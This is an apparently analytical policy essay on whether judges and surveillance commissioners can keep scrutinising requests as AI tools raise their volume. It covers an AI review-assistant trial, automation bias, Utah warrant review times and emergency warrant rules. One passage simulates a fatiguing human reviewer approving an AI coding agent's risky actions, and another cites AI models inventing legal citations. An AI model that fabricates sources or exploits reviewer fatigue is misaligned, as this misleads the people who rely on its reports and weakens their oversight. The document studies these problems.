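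To test it, the researchers recruited 66 law students and gave them an 80-minute training course designed with a court attorney. They then randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with ten minutes for each, and used a checklist to judge seven broad requirements. Both groups used the same files and checklist. The researchers compared 204 reviews from each group with an answer key built from three independent reviews of every case.

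| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on a requirement | 88% | 94% |
| Average time on a requirement | 49 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Cases caught that should have failed outright (11 in all) | 8 | 9 |
| Cases caught in which the amount was too high (18 in all) | 11 | 17 |
| Cases caught that needed a correction (44 in all) | 38 | 39 |

Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, or 6.0%, and time fell by 25.9%. The gains were largest where students had to search many pages for a fact. For example, errors about the balance owed fell by 62%, and errors about the date of the last payment fell by 47%. Accuracy barely improved when students compared the amount in the creditor's request with the amount in its original complaint. The assisted students caught more of these mismatches but also objected to more sound requests.

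For an approving body, the last three rows matter more than the overall accuracy. The assisted students caught just one more of the 11 cases that should have failed outright, which could easily be chance. Much of the overall gain came from fewer mistaken objections to sound cases. That would help an approving body, because unnecessary refusals delay investigations, but its main job is to stop bad requests. The study includes too few seriously defective cases to show how much an assistant helps reviewers catch them.

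The students over-relied on the assistant to some extent. About 7% of its recommendations were wrong, or roughly 100 of the 1,428 in these reviews. The assisted students corrected most of these errors, but the unassisted students tended to do better on the same questions, so some assisted students had followed bad advice on points they would probably have got right alone. The difference was a few cases per requirement, and the students gained more from following good advice than they lost from following bad advice.

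The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, only one percentage point less than the students who used it, and that gap could be due to chance. On questions like these, human review evidently adds little accuracy once the assistant is this good. The main reasons to keep a human would then be to take responsibility for the decision and to judge questions the software can't settle.

Worledge and colleagues acknowledge the limits of a four-hour simulation. The students were new to the work and had two and a half times as long per case as the court's staff. Even without help, they rejected more bad cases than the court does. Under the court's real time pressure, the assistant might help more, because unaided reviewers would miss more, but reviewers might also stop opening the links. Habits could also change over months of use. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court, which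 should provide much better evidence on over-reliance.

The time savings are useful but would not let an approving body keep up with a very large increase in requests. If the British communications data office saved 25.9% of the time on each request, the same staff could handle about 471,000 a year with the same care, instead of 349,097. Requests growing at 8% a year would reach that number in about four years. Ten million requests that each used to take half an hour would still need about 2,300 reviewers, down from 3,125. GPT-4.1 was already an old model when the study appeared, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but a reviewer who checks the quotations will still need time to read them.

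Most of the requirements in the study were also matters of record, such as whether a file contains a signed declaration. Questions like whether a wiretap is proportionate have no such definite answer. The study therefore did not cover failures to show necessity or proportionality, which are the problems that British communications data officials see most.

### Whether judges follow machine advice too readily

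People often accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In aviation and monitoring work, it has led people to follow bad advice and overlook problems the system didn't flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes similar evidence for newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, but notes that the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions. Judges answer for their decisions in writing and often in public, so they might resist automation bias better than most people.

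The available evidence on judges supports this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on the risk scores that some American courts use when deciding on bail, sentences and parole. These scores estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime, typically from a few facts such as age and criminal record. The review found no sign that judges rely too heavily on the scores. Judges frequently override them, and in Virginia their influence on sentencing fell over time.

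In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw a score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Their decisions were no more or less accurate at predicting reoffending than those of judges who didn't see it. These results are disappointing for supporters of the scores, but they also count against the fear that judges simply do what a computer suggests.

This is limited comfort, because the judges may have had good reason to ignore the scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one comparison in which the same kind of score made more mistakes than judges did. Judges who were sceptical of a mediocre tool might still trust one that was right 93% of the time. A high override rate doesn't show good judgement either. A study of 62 bail judges found that some did better than the algorithm by overriding it, apparently because they used extra information well. Others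 did worse, partly because they jailed people with out-of-state addresses, which were a poor guide to the risk.

Fluent written advice may also affect judges differently from a score. A score of four out of six gives no reasons for a judge who disagrees to rebut, whereas a language model can write two pages, in the correct legal terms, on why a wiretap is necessary. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that such explanations make AI advice seem more credible than the output of older automated systems. Manrique and colleagues also had models write free-text answers about Colombian law. Models whose answers addressed the question most directly tended to be less accurate, and about half of the legal provisions that the models cited were wrong or did not exist. The models had no search tools, so an assistant connected to the statutes should do better, but the result suggests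 that judges can't tell whether an answer is correct from how relevant it sounds.

Legal professionals have noticed the same problem. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), Polish officials who decide public procurement appeals assessed judgments that AI models had written for the qualifying exam. One comment was that such a judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Those models are now out of date. In *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) describes a federal judge in New Jersey who, in July 2025, withdrew an opinion that contained invented quotations and a reference to a case that apparently did not exist. Gultekin-Várkonyi presents these as AI fabrications and concludes that the legal profession should be very reluctant to use such systems. The incident shows that false text can reach a signed opinion, but not how often this happens.

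Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review leaves out AI systems that write or summarise legal text, so it doesn't show whether judges defer to them. But it includes an older finding that suggests they might. A 1975 study found that judges setting bail relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation, although they claimed to weigh many factors. Judges can evidently defer to advice that comes from a trusted source in a familiar form, and an AI memorandum is much more like a prosecutor's recommendation or a staff attorney's analysis than like a risk score.

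On the other hand, written advice is easier to check if the software cites its evidence. A judge can't confirm that a defendant has a 35% chance of reoffending, but can click on a quotation to see whether it supports a claim. This may be why the Los Angeles students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. The design of the advice could therefore matter more than whether it is a number or prose.

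Caseload is another reason for doubt, because research on automation bias finds that workload affects how people respond to advice, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note. An approving body would probably adopt an assistant because it had too many requests, which is when its staff would have the least time to check the assistant's work. Fatigue can weaken review even without AI advice, but an assistant gives a tired reviewer an easy answer to accept. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) reports that courts in Shenzhen, China, already use a language model at 85 steps of their process and in almost all civil and commercial cases. It also reports concerns about over-reliance there but does not measure it. The risk-score studies are therefore weak evidence about how a busy official would use a fluent assistant. The Los Angeles experiment is much closer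 to that situation, but it lasted only four hours.

### How consistent judges are without AI

Human judges can decide similar cases differently, but critics of AI assistance sometimes compare it with an ideal judge who reads everything and treats like cases alike. The best-known evidence comes from American immigration courts, where judges decide whether people who fear persecution at home may stay. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study, found that among Miami judges who heard at least 50 cases from Colombian applicants, one granted asylum in 5% of cases and another in 88%. The Government Accountability Office later found that judges' grant rates in New York ranged from 22.9% to 83.3% for people who had applied before the government tried to remove them. Courts mostly assign judges at random, so these figures seemed to show that an applicant's future depended on luck.

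*Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (Auerbach and Sobel, 2026) argues that this picture is exaggerated. The most and least generous judges in a court may be unlike the rest, and they may have served in different years or received different kinds of cases. For cases filed between 2007 and 2014, Auerbach and Sobel compared each judge with another who was holding hearings on the same day and could have received the case instead, and estimated how often the two would have reached the same result.

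No two judges decided the same case, so how often they would agree can't be measured directly. Depending on what one assumes about evidence missing from the records, average agreement in the 16 busiest courts could be from 62.7% to 88.4%. Auerbach and Sobel favour about 78%, which assumes that the unrecorded merits of a case lead judges to agree as much as recorded facts such as nationality do. They conclude that the broad condemnation of immigration judges is largely unsubstantiated.

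Their method is fairer than comparing the two most extreme judges, but the result is not very reassuring. Agreement of 78% means that more than one case in five would have ended differently with another judge. If judges had decided at random while keeping to their court's average grant rate, they would still have agreed 67.5% of the time. About 60% of the cases ended without a judge granting or denying asylum, for example because the applicant withdrew, and these were counted as "not granted". That probably makes judges look more alike than they were when they ruled on the merits. In New York, three of the 20 busiest judges still granted asylum at least 22 percentage points less often than the court as a whole, and four at least 22 points more often.

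The level of agreement between judges does not show whether their decisions were right. Some courts had very high agreement because their judges granted almost nobody asylum. But the disparities do undermine the worked example's assumption that a human alone misses a fixed 20% of bad requests. One reviewer might miss 5% and another 40%, and an agency's request may reach either. An assistant that showed every reviewer the same evidence could narrow that range. However, if it consistently missed the same kind of problem, it would bias every reviewer in the same direction and remove the disagreements that might have exposed the error.

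The outcome of a British warrant request could depend on the commissioner as much as the outcome of an asylum case depends on the judge, and the published figures would not show it. At a refusal rate of 13 in 7,200, two commissioners who would refuse completely different requests would still agree on 99.6% of all requests.

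## Whether scrutiny weakens as volume rises

The British commissioners refuse only about one request in 550. Either the agencies send them almost nothing that deserves refusal, or the commissioners approve much of what they should refuse. If they are careful now, a surge of AI-driven requests could make them careless, but if they are already careless, keeping the caseload steady would preserve very little scrutiny.

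### What an approval rate can show

The share of requests that a reviewer refuses depends on how many bad ones arrive and how many of those the reviewer catches. The table shows three imaginary offices that each receive 10,000 requests and never refuse a good one.

| Bad requests received | Share of them caught | Requests refused | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 200 | 0 |
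| 400 | 50% | 200 | 200 |
| 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 1,800 |

An office that catches every bad request and one that catches a tenth of them could both publish an approval rate of 98%. Changes in the rate over time are just as hard to interpret. Strict reviewers may end up with a high approval rate because agencies learn not to send them weak requests. And if AI drafting doubled the share of bad requests while the approval rate stayed the same, reviewers would be catching only half as large a share of them as before.

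To tell whether applicants are careful or reviewers are careless, it helps to know how long reviewers spend on each request, what they make applicants change, and how many faults are found afterwards. Faults found later are the most informative, but when surveillance is secret, someone has to look for them. Review time and required changes are easier to record but also easier to misread.

In 2013, when press reports often cited its approval rate of over 99%, the US surveillance court began counting the changes it prompted. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, explained to the Senate Judiciary Committee that this rate covers only final applications, not the drafts that the government changed or dropped. From July to September 2013, the court prompted substantive changes in 24.4% of matters, either to the information the government provided or to the powers it received. This figure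 excludes corrections of typing errors.

This is good evidence that somebody was reading the applications, but it doesn't show how much the changes protected anyone. Both an extra paragraph about a phone number and a much narrower order might count as substantive. Walton conceded that deciding whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, could be a judgement call because most of the exchanges were informal. In CIO, the law professor Stephen Vladeck called the figure practically useless without a better sense of what the court was pushing back on.

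An NPR report carried by the Missouri radio station KBIA (2013) pointed out that Walton's letters can also be read less favorably. Court staff sometimes met government lawyers two or three times a week, which might suggest that they worked together too closely. But a reviewer who wants corrections has to talk to the applicant, so the number of meetings is not strong evidence either.

Lawfare argued that the surveillance court looks strict compared with the courts that approve ordinary criminal wiretaps. Those courts turned down five of 13,593 applications from 2008 to 2012, an approval rate of 99.96%. But this comparison has the same weakness as the original criticism. Walton noted that ordinary wiretap applications go through a similar drafting process, so those judges may also have demanded many changes that the statistics don't count.

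### Three-minute reviews in Utah

Researchers have seldom measured how judges review warrants. UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026) reports four empirical studies in the past 45 years, not counting the largest, which comes from Utah. Police there apply for search warrants through an electronic system that records, to the second, when a judge opens an application and decides it. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) used these records in *Unwarranted Warrants* to study 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers sent to 119 judges between March 2017 and January 2020.

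| Outcome | Applications | Fastest tenth took less than | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 57 seconds | 2 min 50 s |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2 min 33 s | 6 min 54 s |
| Withdrawn | 1,453 | 30 seconds | 6 min 32 s |
| All | 33,465 | 57 seconds | 3 min 3 s |

Judges approved 93% of applications on the first attempt and 98% eventually, excluding those that were withdrawn. The recorded times include any editing of the warrant and any interruptions, so judges spent even less time reading than the table shows.

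Three minutes may be enough to review a typical application. The median approved application had 979 words, which would take an average adult about four minutes to read. But roughly half of that was standard wording, such as the officer's qualifications, and the facts took up only 465 words, or about two minutes of reading. A judge who knew where to find the facts could read them and have about a minute left to think.

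More troubling, judges spent hardly any longer on long applications than on short ones. The correlation between length and review time was 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and it was no higher when de Figueiredo and colleagues measured only the length of the facts. After adjusting for the judge's background, the type of crime and other differences, they found that an extra 600 words added about a minute. Still, they estimate that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the applications they approved. Leaving out resubmissions and near-identical applications made little difference to the review times.

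The researchers also read 231 approved applications chosen at random, and another 40 that judges had approved within a minute. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time raid without knocking, which the police had justified in almost 2,700 words of dense facts. Another took 39 seconds to approve a warrant for a rose gold iPhone with a broken screen protector. The warrant didn't identify the phone's owner, so on its face it covered any phone that fitted the description. In the larger sample, the researchers found several applications with very thin evidence, but they give no overall error rate, so the study shows that hurried judges approve some faulty warrants but not how many.

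A slower reading could catch some faults, though not all. In Louisville, Kentucky, a judge reportedly signed five no-knock warrants in twelve minutes in 2020, including one for the home of Breonna Taylor, whom police shot dead in the raid. The application for that warrant offered little or no evidence that officers needed to enter without knocking, and a careful reader could have noticed that. Investigators later found that officers had also lied to get the warrant, and more time with the papers might not have exposed the lie.

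Judges in Utah took more than twice as long to deny an application as to approve one. Denials should in principle be quicker, because a judge can stop reading as soon as one legal requirement is missing. De Figueiredo and colleagues infer that judges open an application expecting to approve it. The system also asks judges to explain a refusal, which is presumably another reason denials take longer. Either way, approval is faster, so an overloaded judge has a reason to prefer it.

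Even so, the Utah figures give little support to the idea that volume caused the haste. The busiest district, which includes Salt Lake City, received about 15 applications a day, which its duty judge could review in about 46 minutes at three minutes each. Over the whole period, caseloads ranged from 112 to 419 applications per judge across districts, yet the median approval took close to 2 minutes 50 seconds in six of the eight districts. In a 1985 study that de Figueiredo and colleagues cite, researchers observed 84 warrant proceedings in person and found a median of 2 minutes 12 seconds. Judges were evidently reviewing warrants this quickly long before electronic systems made it easier to apply.

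The number of warrants understates a duty judge's workload, because the same judge also handles arrest warrants, protective orders and first decisions on bail, some of them in the middle of the night. De Figueiredo and colleagues did not test whether a judge reads faster on a busy night than on a quiet one, so volume may matter more than the comparison between districts suggests.

The study offers better evidence on whether making applications easier to write leads to more of them. Utah officers start from templates that fill in the routine wording, and warrant applications rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 37 a day in 2019. The researchers suspect that the electronic system contributed to the rise, along with the growth of digital evidence and new laws requiring warrants for it. Unlike the AI-written complaints to data regulators, these applications came from police.

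Approval rates also varied widely among judges in the same district. Some approved nearly every application, while others approved less than 80%. Officers told the researchers that they sometimes held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty. If officers save their weakest applications for lenient judges, those judges should be refusing more than their colleagues, which makes their high approval rates even more worrying.

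Utah's warrant reviews are a poor guide to the US surveillance court. A Utah judge usually reviews a warrant alone and seldom passes it to a clerk, whereas a surveillance court judge normally has a week and a staff attorney's help. The British officials who decide phone record requests are more like the Utah judges, since they also work through a queue of short, similar applications. But they have more time for each one, and in 2024 they returned about 9% for more work, while the Utah judges denied about 6% of first submissions.

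### The Kansas newspaper raid

In August 2023, police in Marion, Kansas, raided the newsroom of the Marion County Record and the homes of its publisher and a councilwoman. They suspected a reporter of identity theft because she had looked up a driving record in a public state database. Techdirt's *Looks Like The Judge Who OK'ed A Raid On A Small Town* (2024) reported that the magistrate, Laura Viar, had read the warrants only after signing them.

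It is less certain what Viar read and when. In a letter to the state's judicial conduct panel, she wrote that she had begun looking over the papers when the police chief was called back to swear to them, and that she signed after he had done so. According to The Lawrence Times' *Judge who authorized Kansas newspaper raid escapes discipline with secret conflicting explanation* (2024), her account conflicts with court documents in which the chief and the county attorney described how the papers reached her. Viar insisted that she had verified the chief's statements under oath before approving the warrants. But an oath commits the officer only to the facts, so the judge still has to decide whether those facts amount to a crime and whether the law allows police to search a newspaper for evidence of it.

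The panel dismissed the complaints against Viar but informally advised her to take enough time to review all the documents and research the law before issuing a warrant, according to Sunflower State Radio's *Kansas disciplinary panel dismisses complaint against judge who authorized newspaper raid* (2023). Viar said she had asked the chief whether the warrants were urgent because she had other things to deal with. This suggests ordinary time pressure rather than a flood of applications, and one disputed case can't show whether judges are becoming less careful.

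### Reviewers who get less time

Judges with heavy and light caseloads can differ in many other ways, so comparing them provides little evidence about the effect of workload. Better evidence comes from reviewers whose available time changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of what they were reviewing.

American patent examiners are the best example. The US Patent Office sets the hours an examiner should spend on each application, and each move to a higher pay grade cuts that allowance by roughly 10 to 15%. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) follows individual examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so a newly promoted examiner should receive much the same mix as before.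 Some other promotions and pay rises leave the allowance unchanged, which helps separate the effect of time from the other effects of promotion.

Frakes and Wasserman found that promoting patent examiners from the lowest grade studied to the highest, which roughly halves their time per application, raised the share of applications they granted by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. With less time, examiners searched less for earlier inventions. They also made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most work because the examiner has to combine several earlier sources to show that the invention was an obvious next step.

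The additional patents seem to have been weaker. Their inventors were less likely to win protection for the same inventions in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, applicants were no more likely to appeal against rejections by time-pressed examiners. The mistakes therefore seem to have been mostly wrongful approvals.

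Like patent examiners, judges who are short of time would probably err towards approval, even though their legal default is different. An examiner must grant an application unless he or she can state a reason for rejecting it, while a judge must refuse a warrant unless the evidence justifies it, so a judge who ran out of time should in theory refuse. In practice, though, refusing takes more effort than approving. Judges of the surveillance court and British commissioners have to give written reasons when they refuse, and the Utah judges took longer over denials.

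The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. An examiner can always use another hour to search the technical literature, while a judge mostly works from the papers the agency has supplied and may have nothing more to look up. But the examiners spent 19 hours on an average application. If cutting an allowance that generous makes reviewers more lenient, approving bodies that give each case a few hours can't assume they are safe from the same effect.

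Frakes and Wasserman later estimated that more thorough patent examination would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in legal and application costs. Much of the savings would go to companies that would otherwise have to fight bad patents in court, so they have a reason to press for better examination. People under unlawful surveillance have the same interest in better review, but they usually don't know they are being watched.

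A second natural experiment began after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when new deportation policies sent an unexpected surge of immigration cases to some federal appeal courts. *Lightened Scrutiny* (2011), by the law professor Bert Huang, examined the same courts' civil cases, which had nothing to do with immigration. According to de Figueiredo and colleagues' summary, the overburdened courts began to find fewer problems in trial judges' rulings. The change in deportation policy is no reason to think that trial judges had become better at civil cases, so the most likely explanation is that the appeal judges were reviewing rulings less closely.

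This result is the most relevant one for judges with legal staff, because federal appeal judges have law clerks and their scrutiny still seems to have weakened. They also review somebody else's decision, much as a British commissioner reviews the Home Secretary's, and letting a decision stand usually takes less work than overturning it. But appeal judges hear from lawyers on both sides, and the losing side will point out problems in a ruling. A commissioner hears only from the agency, so a similar loss of attention could do more damage in a commissioner's review. The appeal judges may still have caught clear errors as well as ever, and given trial judges the benefit of the doubt on close questions.

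Working faster does not always mean making more mistakes. De Figueiredo and colleagues also cite an unpublished 2023 study by Jonathan Petkun, who found that deadlines made judges work faster but found mixed evidence on whether judges also made more errors. Some courts may have enough spare capacity to absorb extra work for a while without much harm.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

None of these studies shows how many requests a reviewer can handle before scrutiny begins to fail. Turan chose some numbers for this limit and simulated what would follow. In his model, a reviewer catches every dangerous request up to a capacity $C$. After that, each further request lowers the chance of catching a dangerous one by two percentage points, until it reaches 20% and stays there. For the request in position $\ell$, the chance is

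$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

With a capacity of 50 requests, the reviewer has an 80% chance of catching a danger in the 60th request and a 20% chance in each request from the 90th onwards.

Turan applied this curve to 125 actions that an AI coding agent might propose, such as deleting files or publishing software. He counted 83 of them as dangerous because he had labelled them as needing approval or a ban. Software scored every action for risk and referred the riskier ones to the simulated reviewer, while the rest went ahead without review. He then varied the share referred.

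| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Referring every action is worse because harmless actions use up the reviewer's attention before some of the dangerous ones arrive. This holds only if the software has some ability to tell the two apart. If it picked actions at random, referring everything would be safest, because even the most tired reviewer in the model still catches one dangerous action in five. The model therefore supports showing reviewers fewer actions only if the software screens them reasonably well.

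The same curve can apply to an approving body that has to read every request. If bad requests are spread evenly through the pile, a reviewer with a capacity of 50 would miss none of them in a pile of 50, about 24% in a pile of 100 and about 52% in a pile of 200. As the pile grew, the reviewer would stop more bad requests in total but a smaller share of them.

These percentages follow from the assumed curve, and Turan says he simulated a reviewer rather than studying real ones. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh and never recovers by taking a break. About two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, which is presumably far more than the share of surveillance requests that are unlawful. The labels are also disputable, because three AI-simulated reviewers that labelled the same actions agreed only moderately with one another.

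Judges with few cases are well below the limits in the model. The surveillance court's duty judge decided about five applications per working day in 2018, and a British commissioner decides about seven, so even a capacity of ten would be enough. If the commissioner's load rose tenfold to 70 a day, the share of bad requests missed would depend almost entirely on the assumed capacity. A commissioner who started fresh each morning would miss 6% with a capacity of 50 and 46% with a capacity of ten. Nobody has measured which capacity is closer to the truth, though a long file on a hacking warrant is surely more tiring to review than a one-line computer command.

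Attention can fade from repetition as well as from a long day. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue in people who repeatedly approve an AI agent's steps, and they also expect anyone who supervises automated systems to lose skill. British commissioners get little practice at refusing, with 13 refusals in 2024, or about one each. But they get more practice at questioning applications, and they don't supervise a machine, so the comparison may not hold. It would become more relevant if an agency's AI drafted most of what they read and nearly all of it was sound.

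### What legal staff can absorb

The surveillance court's staff attorneys help its judges considerably in handling a rising caseload, because they find many of the problems first. The court also keeps the attorney's analysis of each application and the judge's notes, so whoever handles a renewal can see what worried the last judge. Adding attorneys should also be easier than adding judges, because Congress has fixed the number of judges at eleven.

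But the attorneys' work grows with the number of applications. If 24.4% of the 1,318 applications in 2018 had needed substantive changes, the staff would have had to negotiate about 320 sets of changes. With ten times as many applications of the same quality, the number would be about 3,200. Without more attorneys, the staff would have to ask fewer questions about each application, and the judge would receive analyses that listed fewer problems. The judge could not easily tell whether an application was sound or the attorney had rushed. The difference would not be visible in the published approval rate either, which could stay just as high while the staff demanded fewer changes.

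## Which state actions can wait for a human decision

Speed and volume are separate problems for an approving body. More staff attorneys would let the surveillance court handle more applications in a year, but they wouldn't help it answer one in thirty seconds. A body with two cases a week can be too slow for one of them, while the British communications data office gets about 900 applications a day and is quick enough for most of them.

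An approving body can cut the delay before a review begins by keeping someone on duty. British officials aim to decide the most urgent requests they handle within six hours, and Utah's judges spend about three minutes on a typical warrant, sometimes in the middle of the night. A three-minute review is a poor one, but an agency that can wait half an hour could get a reasonable review if a reviewer is free. Human approval is impossible only when an action has to happen within seconds or a few minutes.

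### Delay and reversibility

Whether an action should wait depends mainly on how much harm the delay would cause and whether officials could undo the action if it turned out to be wrong.

| | Officials can mostly undo it | Nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting costs little | Suspending a welfare benefit | Tapping a suspect's phone in a long investigation |
| Waiting costs a lot | Blocking an attack on a computer network | Killing someone who is about to attack |

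If software flags a benefit claim as fraudulent, the government loses at most a few payments by waiting two weeks for an official to review it. If the government stops the payments without waiting and the software is wrong, it can pay the arrears later, but it can't reverse an eviction that happened in the meantime. The student visa terminations of 2025 were similar. Officials could restore a record in moments, but a student might already have left the country. Nothing in the government's account suggests that waiting another month would have done any harm.

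Listening to a private call can't be undone, so a wiretap needs approval first, and in a long investigation there is time to get it. But if the suspects plan to talk tonight, the same wiretap belongs in the bottom row of the grid. The grid therefore works better for classifying individual cases than for classifying legal powers.

The comparison can be written as a rule. Let $p$ be the chance that a proposed action is wrongful, $q$ the chance that a reviewer would stop a wrongful one, $H$ the harm from a wrongful action that nobody could repair later, and $L$ the cost of delaying a justified one. Approval should come first when

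$$p\,q\,H > (1-p)\,L$$

Suppose 1% of the network addresses that a defensive system blocks belong to innocent companies. Each wrongful block costs £500 before someone lifts it, and a reviewer would catch 80% of the mistakes. Reviewing each block before it takes effect would save £4 on average, so it is worthwhile only if delaying a justified block costs less than about £4. During a real attack, the delay would usually cost far more. Prior review is worthwhile for most wiretaps, because a wrongful one does a lot of harm and delaying a justified one does little.

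The rule leaves out the value to a person of having someone independent consider their case. It also depends on $L$, which the agency estimates and has an incentive to exaggerate. If reviewers are so rushed that $q$ is close to zero, waiting for them achieves nothing, so an approving body that has become a formality loses its best argument against the agency acting without it.

### Acting first and asking afterwards

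Surveillance laws usually handle urgent cases by letting the agency start and requiring it to seek approval soon afterwards. In the United States, the Attorney General can authorise emergency surveillance if the facts would justify a court order and there isn't time to get one. The current law, in govinfo's *Issuance of order*, requires the Attorney General to inform a surveillance court judge at the time and to apply for an order within seven days. Without an order, the surveillance must end after seven days, or earlier if the judge refuses.

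After a refusal, the government can't use the material in any court or other official proceeding. A wider ban covers only information about US persons. Officials can't use that information in any other way without the person's consent, unless it indicates a threat of death or serious injury and the Attorney General approves. The emergency provision does not itself require anyone to destroy the material. The Attorney General, who authorised the surveillance, also assesses whether the government has obeyed these limits.

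The public can't tell how often emergency authorisations are used. Under the rules in Justia's *Report of electronic surveillance*, the yearly report combines targets under court orders and emergency authorisations, and rounds the total to the nearest 500. A 2015 version of the rules on Justia also required the Attorney General to report the number of emergency uses and how many the court later approved or denied, but that report goes to congressional committees.

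In Britain, a minister or senior official can issue an urgent warrant before a judicial commissioner has approved it. For hacking, *Approval of warrants issued in urgent cases* gives the commissioner until the end of the third working day after the warrant is issued to approve or refuse it. Because weekends and holidays don't count, a warrant issued on the Thursday before Easter could run for a week before a commissioner had to decide. The same rule applies to interception.

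If the commissioner refuses, the warrant lapses and the agency must stop as soon as is reasonably practicable. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the commissioner may then order the destruction of the material or restrict its use, but doesn't have to do either. Before deciding, the commissioner can ask for the views of any "affected party", which the Act defines as the person who issued the warrant and the person it was addressed to, but not the person under surveillance. Whatever the agency did before the refusal remains lawful.

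IPCO reported that 264 of the 3,058 interception warrants in 2024 (about 9%) were urgent, as were 565 of the 3,028 hacking warrants (about 19%). IPCO's *Annual Report 2017*, from before the double lock applied to these warrants, records that ministers approved 341 urgent ones in a year with about 3,500 interception warrants. The urgent share of interception has therefore not grown, which is mildly reassuring. The urgent warrants in the 2017 report included cases with a threat to life or a large drug delivery expected within 24 hours. IPCO's table of refusals doesn't separate urgent warrants from others, so it doesn't show whether commissioners find it harder to refuse something that has already begun.

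The European Union has a similar rule for police use of live facial recognition. Article 5 of its AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, bans police from using it in public places except to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A member state must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and a court or an independent authority must approve each use. The July 2026 amendments to the Act, published on EUR-Lex, added new bans to Article 5 but did not change these rules.

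In an urgent case, police may start using facial recognition without approval if they request it within 24 hours. Under Recital 35 of the EU's AI Act, which explains the rules, this applies only when getting approval first was "effectively and objectively impossible", and police should explain why they didn't ask earlier. If the authority refuses, police must stop immediately and delete the data and the results. This is stricter than the American and British rules, although police can keep footage they obtained lawfully under another law. The Act also forbids decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on a facial recognition match, but an officer who sees a match may still stop the wrong person before anyone reviews the request, and deleting the data can't undo an arrest.

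Sweden's law took effect on 1 July 2026. According to the Riksdag's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*, police need a permit from a prosecutor or a court, and the same 24-hour rule applies in urgent cases. Swedish prosecutors lead many criminal investigations themselves, so a prosecutor's permit may be a weaker check than a judge's. The examples of urgency in Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition* include a suspect who is dangerous to the public or might commit more crimes. That could describe most people wanted for a gang shooting, and it sounds much looser than the Commission's wording. The AI Act requires yearly reports on the number and outcome of requests the authorities decided, but Sweden won't have a full year of figures until mid-2027.

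| | US emergency surveillance | UK urgent warrants | EU live facial recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Government applies within 7 days | Commissioner decides by the end of the third working day | Police request approval within 24 hours |
| If nobody decides | Surveillance ends after 7 days | Warrant expires after the fifth working day unless renewed | Article 5 sets no limit |
| Material after a refusal | Limits on use | Commissioner may order destruction or limit use | Police delete data and results |
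| Latest yearly count | No separate public figure | 829 in 2024 for interception and hacking | No full year yet in Sweden |

The second row would matter most if AI multiplied the number of urgent cases. If an overloaded American court failed to reach an application, the surveillance would still have to stop. The European deadline applies to the police request but not to the authority's answer, so unless national law adds a limit, a slow authority could leave the cameras running for days.

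### The proposal for a drone court

Approval after the fact doesn't work for a lethal strike, because a refusal can't restore anyone's life. A judge would have to approve the killing beforehand, and in 2013 American politicians and lawyers argued about whether that was possible.

The debate began in earnest in February, when the Senate was considering John Brennan's nomination as CIA director. Some senators suggested a court modelled on the surveillance court, mainly to review strikes on American citizens abroad. Senator Angus King conceded that a soldier on a battlefield has no time to consult a judge. But he argued that officials often planned a strike over days, weeks or months, which was enough time to make their case to somebody outside the executive branch.

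Jeh Johnson, who had recently left as the Pentagon's top lawyer, saw some benefit in involving judges but doubted it would work. The government's policy was to kill only when a suspect posed an imminent threat and capture wasn't feasible. Either condition could change at the last moment, so a judge's approval might be out of date by the time the aircraft was in position. That May, President Obama said a special court would also raise serious constitutional issues, and Congress never created one.

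King and Johnson were partly talking about different decisions. A judge can decide well in advance whether the evidence shows that a particular man is an enemy commander. But someone has to determine shortly before the strike whether police could arrest him that night, or whether children have just entered the house. A court could therefore approve the target and leave the timing to the military, although its approval would cover only part of what makes a strike lawful.

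The case of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American cleric in Yemen whom officials linked to al-Qaeda, suggests that legal rules were a greater obstacle to court review than lack of time. Newspapers reported in early 2010 that the government had authorised his killing, and his father sued that August to prevent it. A federal judge had more than three months to consider the evidence against al-Awlaki, but dismissed the case in December without deciding whether the killing would be lawful. The judge held that the father had no standing to sue and that the courts were the wrong place to settle the question. A drone strike killed al-Awlaki in September 2011.

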